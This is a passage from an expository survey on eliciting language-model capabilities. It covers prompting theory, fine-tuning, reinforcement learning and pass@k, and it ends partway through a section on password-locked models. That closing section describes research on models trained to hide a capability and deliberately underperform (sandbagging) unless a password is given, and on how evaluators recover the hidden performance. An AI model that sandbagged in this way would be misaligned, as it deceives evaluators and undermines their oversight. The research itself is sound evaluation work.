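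A typical prompt of ten flips from that coin has seven heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Seven heads and three tails bring the odds to about 340 to 1, whereas five heads and no tails bring them to 525 to 1. For any given length, the best prompt is all heads, which the coin would rarely produce.

With a uniform prior, the best prompts contained about 70% heads, but only when both the prompts and the test sequences were long. The share of heads also shifted when some biases were more common in training than others. Nobody can work out the best prompt from the task alone, because it also depends on what else the model has learned.

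Wenliang and colleagues found the same problem with demonstrations by experts. They trained predictors on records of agents of varying skill repeatedly choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each record showed eight plays by one agent, then 300 more by that agent on two new machines. The first eight plays were therefore evidence only of the agent's skill.

When the researchers used plays by the most skilled agent as a prompt, the predictor won less than with the best prompts, and less even than with a handwritten prompt that showed no exploration. The best prompts explored little and mostly stayed with the machine that paid out, probably because this most clearly distinguishes a skilled agent from one that plays at random. Expert demonstrations had to be four times as long to bring the same winnings. If language models infer an author's skill in a similar way, samples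 of typical expert work may not be the best way to get expert answers from them.

Wenliang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on film reviews, with candidate prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best prompt for predicting positive or negative reviews did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews. It took about 1,700 reviews to identify the best prompt even half of the time. Missing the best prompt may matter little, though, because in the coin tasks many prompts were nearly as good.

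One suggested way around the limit for a mixture of tasks is to combine several predictors, each with a prompt for one task. An evaluator could write a separate prompt for each type of question in a benchmark. This works only if something in the question shows which prompt to use.

### Bringing out a skill or teaching a new one

The other limit concerns tasks unlike anything in training. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied this limit through the mechanics of the transformer. They analyzed prefix-tuning, which inserts tuned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Such a prefix can do anything a hard or soft prompt placed before the input can do, so its limits also apply to those prompts.

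In an attention head, let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and let $t_i$ be the head's output for token $i$. If a prefix of one vector takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, then

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i\,v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix and not on the input. Suppose that a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If the prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 30% and 15%, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix can push the head's output in a fixed direction, but it cannot redirect attention from one input token to another. Fine-tuning can do both.

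Petrov and colleagues tested the implications of this by training a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order. It reached 91% accuracy. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% and prefix-tuning reached 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Prefixes worked much better when the network already had the skill. A second transformer learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Its training data didn't indicate which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

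A prefix could also combine skills. In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, a task the network had never seen, but 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a smaller network, low-rank adaptation reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values reached 0%, so the failure was not due to a prefix having too few adjustable values.

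Whether a task counts as new therefore depends on the procedures a network has learned. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues could handle new coefficients because varied training had taught them a general method for finding coefficients, whereas the sorting network had learned only one way to sort.

It is less certain that fixed attention explains these failures. The formula above is exact only within a single layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix also changes the input to later layers, which can change their attention to a limited extent. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes in real language models changed attention patterns considerably, especially when long, but still performed badly. That is evidence against the explanation, but the sorting and counting results do not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

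In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues wrote that these methods "cannot learn" tasks that require new attention patterns, but in the abstract of the 2024 revision they wrote more cautiously that the methods "may not be able to". They also note that they used mostly toy problems and that large models can learn very complex behaviours in pretraining.

### Why universality does not remove the limits

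In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program made of very simple instructions, such as moving one cell to the left on a tape or writing a 1. The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and records each step in its output. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic.

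In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) obtained a similar result for a real language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. They then found a single system prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. The model reads a small window of the string at a time, and a simple loop adds its output to the end. With unlimited time and memory, a model prompted this way could compute anything that any computer can.

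An evaluator cannot infer from this what the model can do in practice. A computer without software is universal too, but it cannot translate French until somebody writes a program for it. In both constructions, whoever writes the input must supply the algorithm, and so must already know how to solve the problem. The model only follows simple rules. Running a program this way would also be extremely slow, since a calculation that takes a laptop one second could require billions of tokens.

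Universality theorems also exist for soft prompts. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that a transformer with only one attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves a related result for a specially built eight-layer transformer.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that results of this kind rely on particular weights, which training may never produce. They prove that random weights are enough. In their construction, each vector of the soft prompt stores one input to the function and its output. The network then averages the stored outputs, emphasizing those whose inputs are close to the new input.

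Because the network is untrained, all the information about the function is in the prompt, which may have to be very long. For a function that changes at a limited rate and has inputs that vary in two dimensions, making the prompt four times as long roughly halves the bound on the error. With ten dimensions, the same reduction requires a prompt 64 times as long.

By contrast, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise some small datasets, whatever the soft prompt. The proof uses two examples that share a token but need different outputs. This is compatible with Hsu and Lai's result because their network reads only one input vector, so it never has to redirect attention between input tokens.

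### The limits of ordinary tokens

Most users can prompt a model only with text (a hard prompt), which can select far fewer behaviours than a soft prompt. Suppose questions and answers are one token long and the vocabulary has three tokens. There are 27 ways to assign an answer to each question, and a one-token prompt can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues prove that, in a transformer built for the purpose, a single soft vector can select any of the 27. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, they got 24,426 different continuations by trying each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt, and at least 46,812 by varying one soft vector.

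Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no fixed transformer can solve every possible task with hard prompts of practical length. They explain that this is consistent with the universality theorems because those theorems use either soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose.

Yu and colleagues conclude from their proofs that a prompt's length should be roughly proportional to the length of the answer. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence as the answer gets longer. A prompt much longer than the question and answer takes up so much of the attention that the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token.

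The theorem does not give the length at which this problem would start in a real model, because that depends on the network. GPT-5.2's accuracy on detective stories was still rising at 128 worked examples, so current models can evidently use prompts far longer than their answers. Step-by-step reasoning may also help with long answers, because the model can restate the instructions as it goes.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. This worst-case result does not rule out finding good prompts for ordinary tasks, but an evaluator who has searched for a long time still cannot be sure that no better prompt exists.

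A prompt that does well in the search may do worse on new questions. Yu and colleagues show that the number of questions needed to rule this out grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 180,000 questions to guarantee that the score in the search and the score on new questions differ by less than ten percentage points. Few benchmarks are close to that size. Because the bound covers every possible prompt, it is probably far too pessimistic for a search among sensible ones, but an evaluator should still test the winning prompt on questions not used in the search.

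### From coins to large models

Genewein and colleagues could compare their networks with the exact answer because they had chosen the training data. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, because even its developer does not know its prior.

The line between known and new tasks is also harder to draw. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor whose prior gives some probability to every process a computer could simulate. No computable task is entirely new to this predictor, and a prompt can bring the predictor as close as desired to any of them. But the prompt may have to be very long, and it is an open problem whether a short one would be enough.

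According to Wakayama and Suzuki's result, a rare task does not need many more examples than a common one, so a very low prior need not be an obstacle in itself. But a real network has limited capacity and may not have learned a very rare task at all.

The limit on mixtures may matter less for language models than for coin predictors. A coin predictor can only be shown flips, but a user can tell a language model that each sequence comes from a 20% coin or an 80% coin. A model that understands this description can work out the right predictions, particularly if it reasons step by step. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar exception, in which the prompt is a program that specifies the mixture. They call it artificial and unlike current pretraining, but a plain instruction can specify the mixture in much the same way if the model has learned to follow instructions.

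Soft prompts fall partly outside the theory. They put a network into internal states that no text would produce, so Bayes' rule does not determine what happens next. Soft prompts still failed on the mixture in the coin experiments, but Genewein and colleagues do not know how far such prompts could reprogram a larger model. The researchers expect soft prompts to beat handwritten ones on large models if there are enough examples for tuning. If so, a test that uses only hard prompts could miss abilities that someone with access to the model's weights could bring out without changing the weights.

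## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

On the inference account, further training can either shift a model's prior over the tasks it already knows or change the likelihoods, which represent what it knows about each task. A prompt can only shift weight between known tasks, so it should reproduce only the gains that come from a shifted prior.

The scaling law of Arora and colleagues shows how the two kinds of change differ. In the earlier example, the right task had a prior of 0.02, and each example had a probability of 0.8 under that task and 0.2 under the alternatives. The table shows the probability of a correct next example after two hypothetical training runs.

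| Training | No examples | 24 examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Raises the prior from 0.02 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Raises the probability under the right task from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A zero-shot test would show a large gain from the first run, although 24 examples in the prompt would have produced as large a gain without training. The test would miss almost everything the model learned in the second run.

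### Fitted priors before and after training

Arora and colleagues looked for these changes in small transformers trained on an equal mixture of the five sources in GINC, the artificial language described earlier. They fine-tuned each network on text from only one source and fitted their law to its behaviour before and after. The fitted prior for that source jumped abruptly as they used more fine-tuning data, and larger networks needed more data before the jump. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Larger amounts also lowered the fitted probability of examples from the other four sources, so the networks lost some of what they had learned about those sources.

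Direct preference optimization had a different effect. It trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In this experiment, the preferred text came from one source and the rejected text from the others. The fitted knowledge of all five sources changed, and even the preferred source became less probable. This can happen because the method rewards only an increase in the ratio of the two probabilities. If they fall from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.05, the ratio rises from 2 to 6 although both responses have become less likely.

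Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior on harmful answers and on three undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples in the prompt, the fitted posterior for these behaviours still approached its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior and left the knowledge in place, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pretraining.

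The return of the behaviour was observed directly, but the claim about priors depends on a formula, and the evidence for it is weak. On the fine-tuned GINC networks, the average errors of the four laws ranged from 0.068 to 0.070, and the Bayesian law had the largest. All four laws fit less well after preference training, and the Bayesian law again did slightly worse than the others.

Changes in different fitted quantities can also be hard to tell apart. In the Bayesian law, halving the efficiency coefficient $K$ delays the point of even odds exactly as much as doubling the prior log odds against the task. If training made a model use each example less efficiently, a noisy curve could make this look like a lower prior. The curve's limit, which is the part that represents knowledge, is also hard to estimate unless the curve has levelled off.

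### Counting the bits that training adds

Another approach measures how much information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. A few examples should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas a new ability should take many. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity that an evaluator can compute from a training log.

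They describe it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes few bits if the model expected that answer and many if it did not. Both then train their copies on the answer, and Alice sends the next one. The total length of her messages for $n$ answers is

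$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first $i-1$ answers. Some of these bits only describe details that even the finished model could not have predicted. The excess description length subtracts them:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions, in bits.

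Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and finish with 0.5. The first trains on only five answers, with losses of 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so its excess is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 bits. The second improves steadily over 100 answers, with an average loss of 1.75, so its excess is 175 − 50 = 125 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the second model had to take in about 40 times as much information.

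The inference account implies an upper limit on this quantity. An ideal Bayesian learner that already knows the right task and assigns it prior probability $\rho$ needs on average at most $-\log_2 \rho$ extra bits to find it. That is 5.6 bits for a prior of 0.02 and 20 bits for one in a million. Gradient descent is less efficient than an ideal learner, so real fine-tuning will exceed the limit. But if a model has to absorb thousands of bits, a shift in the prior is an unlikely explanation.

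Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show how the measure behaves:

- If the training labels are random, the finished model predicts new labels no better than before. The two terms cancel and the excess is about zero, however long the training lasts.
- One label can settle which rule applies. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the answer is "yes", that label carries 10 bits. Such surprises are rare, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average.
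- A rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on a share $\pi$ of the inputs improves the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. A dangerous skill that few test questions require could therefore hardly register.
- If a task combines many separate concepts, the model has to meet all of them before it can generalise. With 50 equally common concepts this takes about 225 examples on average, and the information gained per example rises as the model gets close to full coverage.
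- A model usually learns the answer format before the skill, which causes an early burst of learning. The researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself.

These models suggest a way to tell whether training elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one. As the training set grows, the excess per example should fall steadily if the ability already existed, but may rise before falling if it is new.

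The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that this pattern held across several model families and kinds of task, and that a single example was sometimes enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. The most persuasive test first taught a model to multiply in one notation. According to a preview by Donoway and colleagues, training on a later multiplication task then elicited an existing ability instead of teaching a new one, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

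*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of weights that training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A complex new skill can hardly be stored in so few weights, so most of these gains probably came from abilities the models already had.

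The line between the two cases is not sharp, even for single facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match medical terms with their codes. The model learned codes fastest when it already partly knew them but did not reliably give them as its most probable answer. A test that checks only the most probable answer would count all such facts as new.

Excess description length depends on the training method, so two results are comparable only if the method was the same. The measure also requires a set of correct answers. Donoway and colleagues have so far worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning, but much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

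### What happens with many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes responses that pass a check more probable. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Much of the argument relies on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

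Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once ($1 - 0.95^{100}$), while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

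To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and work out how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the models were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a problem and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark.

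| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 256 attempts. Of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 math competition, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods make models more likely to find solutions they could already find, but often reduce the number of problems they can solve.

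On MATH500, an easier test, the GRPO version still led the base model after 150 steps, by 97.2% to 96.2% with 256 attempts each, and fell behind only later in training. The trained models' output was also less varied, but this did not fully explain why they fell behind. When the researchers raised the temperature until a trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large $k$.

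Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, gave the opposite result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 far outperformed the base model no matter how many attempts each was given. In the theory's terms, distillation added knowledge, which reinforcement learning mostly did not do.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this kind of test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

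Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt had sound reasoning in five of the six clear cases, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are too small to settle the matter. The programming results showed the same pattern as the mathematics results and are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

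### Training as a shift in log odds

The training objective helps to explain why the base model catches up. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[R(x,y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$R$ is 1 if response $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The second term penalises moving away from the starting model, and some methods leave it out. For a single problem, the best solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{\beta}$ and then rescales. If the starting model succeeds with probability $s$ and the trained one with probability $s'$,

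$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta.$$

Ideal training thus adds a constant to the log odds of success, as a demonstration adds evidence for a task. With $\beta = 5$, a success rate of 10% becomes 94%, but a rate of 0.0001% rises only to about 0.015%. Most of the visible improvement would be on problems the model already solved occasionally.

No problem becomes harder in this ideal solution, so it does not explain why trained models lose the ability to solve some problems. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all problems at once, and it uses only the responses that the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the loss of variety can make some of the base model's rare solutions disappear.

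### Similar gains without training

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 256 answers is right. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get a single good answer from a base model without training it or checking its answers. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises the probability $p$ of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales, making likely responses even more likely.

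Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the second opening 84% of the time, because its total probability is higher. The power distribution with $\alpha = 4$ picks the first opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete solution.

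Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the response, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with a chance that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. The procedure generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA).

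| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the base model's mathematics score by 29 points. Without this training, sampling from the base model at a lower temperature raised the score by 19 points, and using power sampling instead raised it by 25. Comparing the trained model with a base model that uses ordinary sampling therefore greatly exaggerates what training adds.

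The programming results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the trained models were trained only on mathematics. This training lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised it to 73.2%. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety and matched the base model's score when both had many attempts. Later work, including *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), has developed the method further.

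### Problems that only the trained model solves

Supporters of the opposite view argue that typical training runs are too short or too narrow to teach anything new. ProRL, a method published in 2025, trains the model for much longer and uses several measures to keep it exploring, such as periodically replacing the reference model it must stay close to.

Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models with 1.5 billion parameters against their starting model, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model thousands of attempts per problem on most benchmarks and recorded which problems it solved at least once. The second ProRL model and the starting model both solved the same 2,388 problems. Only the ProRL model solved a further 48, only the starting model solved 175, and neither solved the remaining 793.

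Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, it has only a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any given 4,096 attempts, so one of two identical models would often solve it while the other did not. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses were more than three times as frequent.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting the legs of a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number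 of attempts tried. Long training can therefore extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts, though it did so on few problems.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. Supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts, at 66.9% against 55.2%. The dataset evidently contained something that the model did not learn through reinforcement learning.

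### Learning from problems with no successes

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no better response to reinforce, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Several studies have found ways around this, so GRPO need not be confined to problems the model can already solve.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on problems it had failed in every earlier attempt. The researchers first rewarded each solution for the share of tests it passed, then rewarded only solutions that passed every test. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) added easier versions of a path-finding task to the training problems, and the model learned to solve the original task, which it had never solved before.

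*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains such results by composition. Reinforcement learning improves steps the model can already do, until it can chain them into a solution it almost never produced before. Suppose a problem has five steps and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in 0.03% of attempts, or about once in 3,000, and would probably fail even with 256 tries. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time.

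In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues make it possible to predict when training will find a rare solution. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. Even when the lock hasn't changed, the key fails 20% of the time. If 5% of locks have changed, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a given lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching tools becomes the better choice when this probability exceeds 44%.

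The models had learned from a simulated player who switched tools with exactly these probabilities, and they copied it closely. After reinforcement learning, they switched less often after one failure and more often after two:

| Failures of the key | Bayesian probability of a changed lock | Probability of switching before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

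The first log odds fell by about 0.9 and the second rose by about 1, whereas a shift in the prior would have moved both in the same direction by the same amount. Training sharpened the models' decisions but did not make their apparent prior for how often locks change any more accurate.

The researchers then made early switching rare in the games used for pretraining. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch early. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. Most runs learned to switch either for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool or for none.

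The outcome depended mainly on how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. If one attempt at problem $i$ succeeds in this way with probability $q_i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number over the whole run is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right].$$

A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch after about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance after 80. With $q = 0.001$ and groups of 16, it would take about 2,200 groups in total to get 35 of them. The rule also worked for the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted.

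Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either sharpen existing behaviour or discover new behaviour, depending on the expected number of successes in a run. Their models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. Still, this is probably the best available explanation for why the earlier studies disagree. Ordinary runs on hard problems produce few successes of a new kind, while partial rewards, easier problems and longer training all produce more.

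As of late 2026, neither side's original position fits all the results. Most gains from standard training are on problems the starting model can sometimes solve, but suitable training can produce abilities that thousands of attempts by the starting model would not reveal. It is unclear how much of the training of leading commercial models is of each kind, because the published comparisons cover only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading developers rarely release the base models needed for a comparison.

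### Predictions and later explanations

The prior-shift picture did predict some of these results. If instruction tuning only makes a behaviour less probable, enough examples should bring it back, as they did in Llama 3.1 8B. The picture also predicts that eliciting a known ability should take few bits, which the experiment with multiplication notation could have contradicted but did not. Finally, it implies that a base model already has much of the ability that reinforcement learning appears to add, and power sampling supports this.

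The picture fits other results only after the fact. It did not imply that preference training would damage knowledge of the preferred source, or that reinforcement learning would leave models able to solve fewer problems overall. The chest game results contradict the simplest version of the picture, because the changes went in opposite directions.

The claim that a solution was already in the base model also risks being unfalsifiable, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. It becomes testable only with a fixed number of attempts, and the answer can change with that number.

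A base model's pass@k does not reliably predict what training will achieve. An evaluator who treats it as the ceiling can greatly overestimate or underestimate the trained model. On Omni-MATH, the base model's pass@256 was 69%, but its trained version reached only 28% with a single attempt. On the problems in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the starting model never succeeded, and training brought it close to 100%.

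None of these studies of reinforcement learning tested the theory's most direct prediction, that a good prompt could achieve the same gains. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no demonstrations, so that the base and RL-trained models would have the same prompt. This made the comparison fair, but it does not show how much of the improvement in pass@1 a few well-chosen examples would have produced.

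## Models trained to hide a known capability

It is hard to test on an ordinary model whether a prompt can match the gains from training, because nobody knows the best score the model could reach. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide something it can do. A password-locked model performs a task well only when a password is in the prompt, so its score with the password shows how much ability there is to find. An evaluator can then try an elicitation method $e$ without the password and calculate the share of the gap it recovers:

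$$R(e) = \frac{S(e) - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% with an elicitation method, the method has recovered 75% of the gap. On an ordinary model, the evaluator would see only the rise from 20% to 65%.

### How researchers build password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B without the password. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The researchers used different problems to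 lock the models, elicit the hidden capability, and run the final test.

By one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability itself does not count. For example, a test of translating French words could not use a prompt that contains a whole French dictionary. The password that unlocks a hidden capability contains no information about the task, so the model's score with the password measures what it already knows.

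Fine-tuning can raise a password-locked model's score above what the password itself unlocks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained one model to underperform on cybersecurity challenges unless it was given a password. The password raised its score by 13 points, but fine-tuning on a single correct solution raised it by about 35. Besides removing the trained underperformance, the fine-tuning must have closed an ordinary elicitation gap or taught the model something. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test.

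### How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than on four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which contains far less information than a complete program and is easier to memorise.

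The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, even with many more answers to train on. On bug explanations, a large gap remained even after training on correct reference answers. Fine-tuning the locked model on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed this gap. A score that levels off during fine-tuning may therefore reflect the quality of the demonstrations rather than the limit of the model's capability. This matters for evaluators who have only an older model's answers to train on.

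Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level worked as well as a sample from all of them. In a model locked on both mathematics and programming, training on one also unlocked the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less even. Transfer was roughly as strong when each domain had its own password, although those models were less well locked to begin with.

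Later work found a limit to this transfer. One of the models Taylor and colleagues built underperformed on many tasks, and training it on a single solution to one task usually raised its scores on the others. But when the model locked only on cybersecurity was trained on a reasoning problem, its reasoning score rose by 7% and its cybersecurity score did not improve. An evaluator who has demonstrations only for related tasks may therefore miss an ability that a model hides on one task.

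### When reinforcement learning works

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to elicit the hidden capability without good demonstrations, using only a check of whether each answer was correct. In one method, expert iteration, the model generated 640 answers per round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best. Over many rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and bug explanations.

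Reinforcement learning recovered the hidden capability only if the locked model was sometimes right. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that imitated it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce, and training recovered much less. When the locked model produced random tokens, training recovered nothing. This agrees with the later finding of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, described above, that the outcome depends on the expected number of successes. Giving the model a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps.

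The researchers also checked whether these locks were unusually shallow because fine-tuning had added them to finished models. They trained small networks from scratch on a toy task with the lock already in the training data. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

### The Elicitation Game

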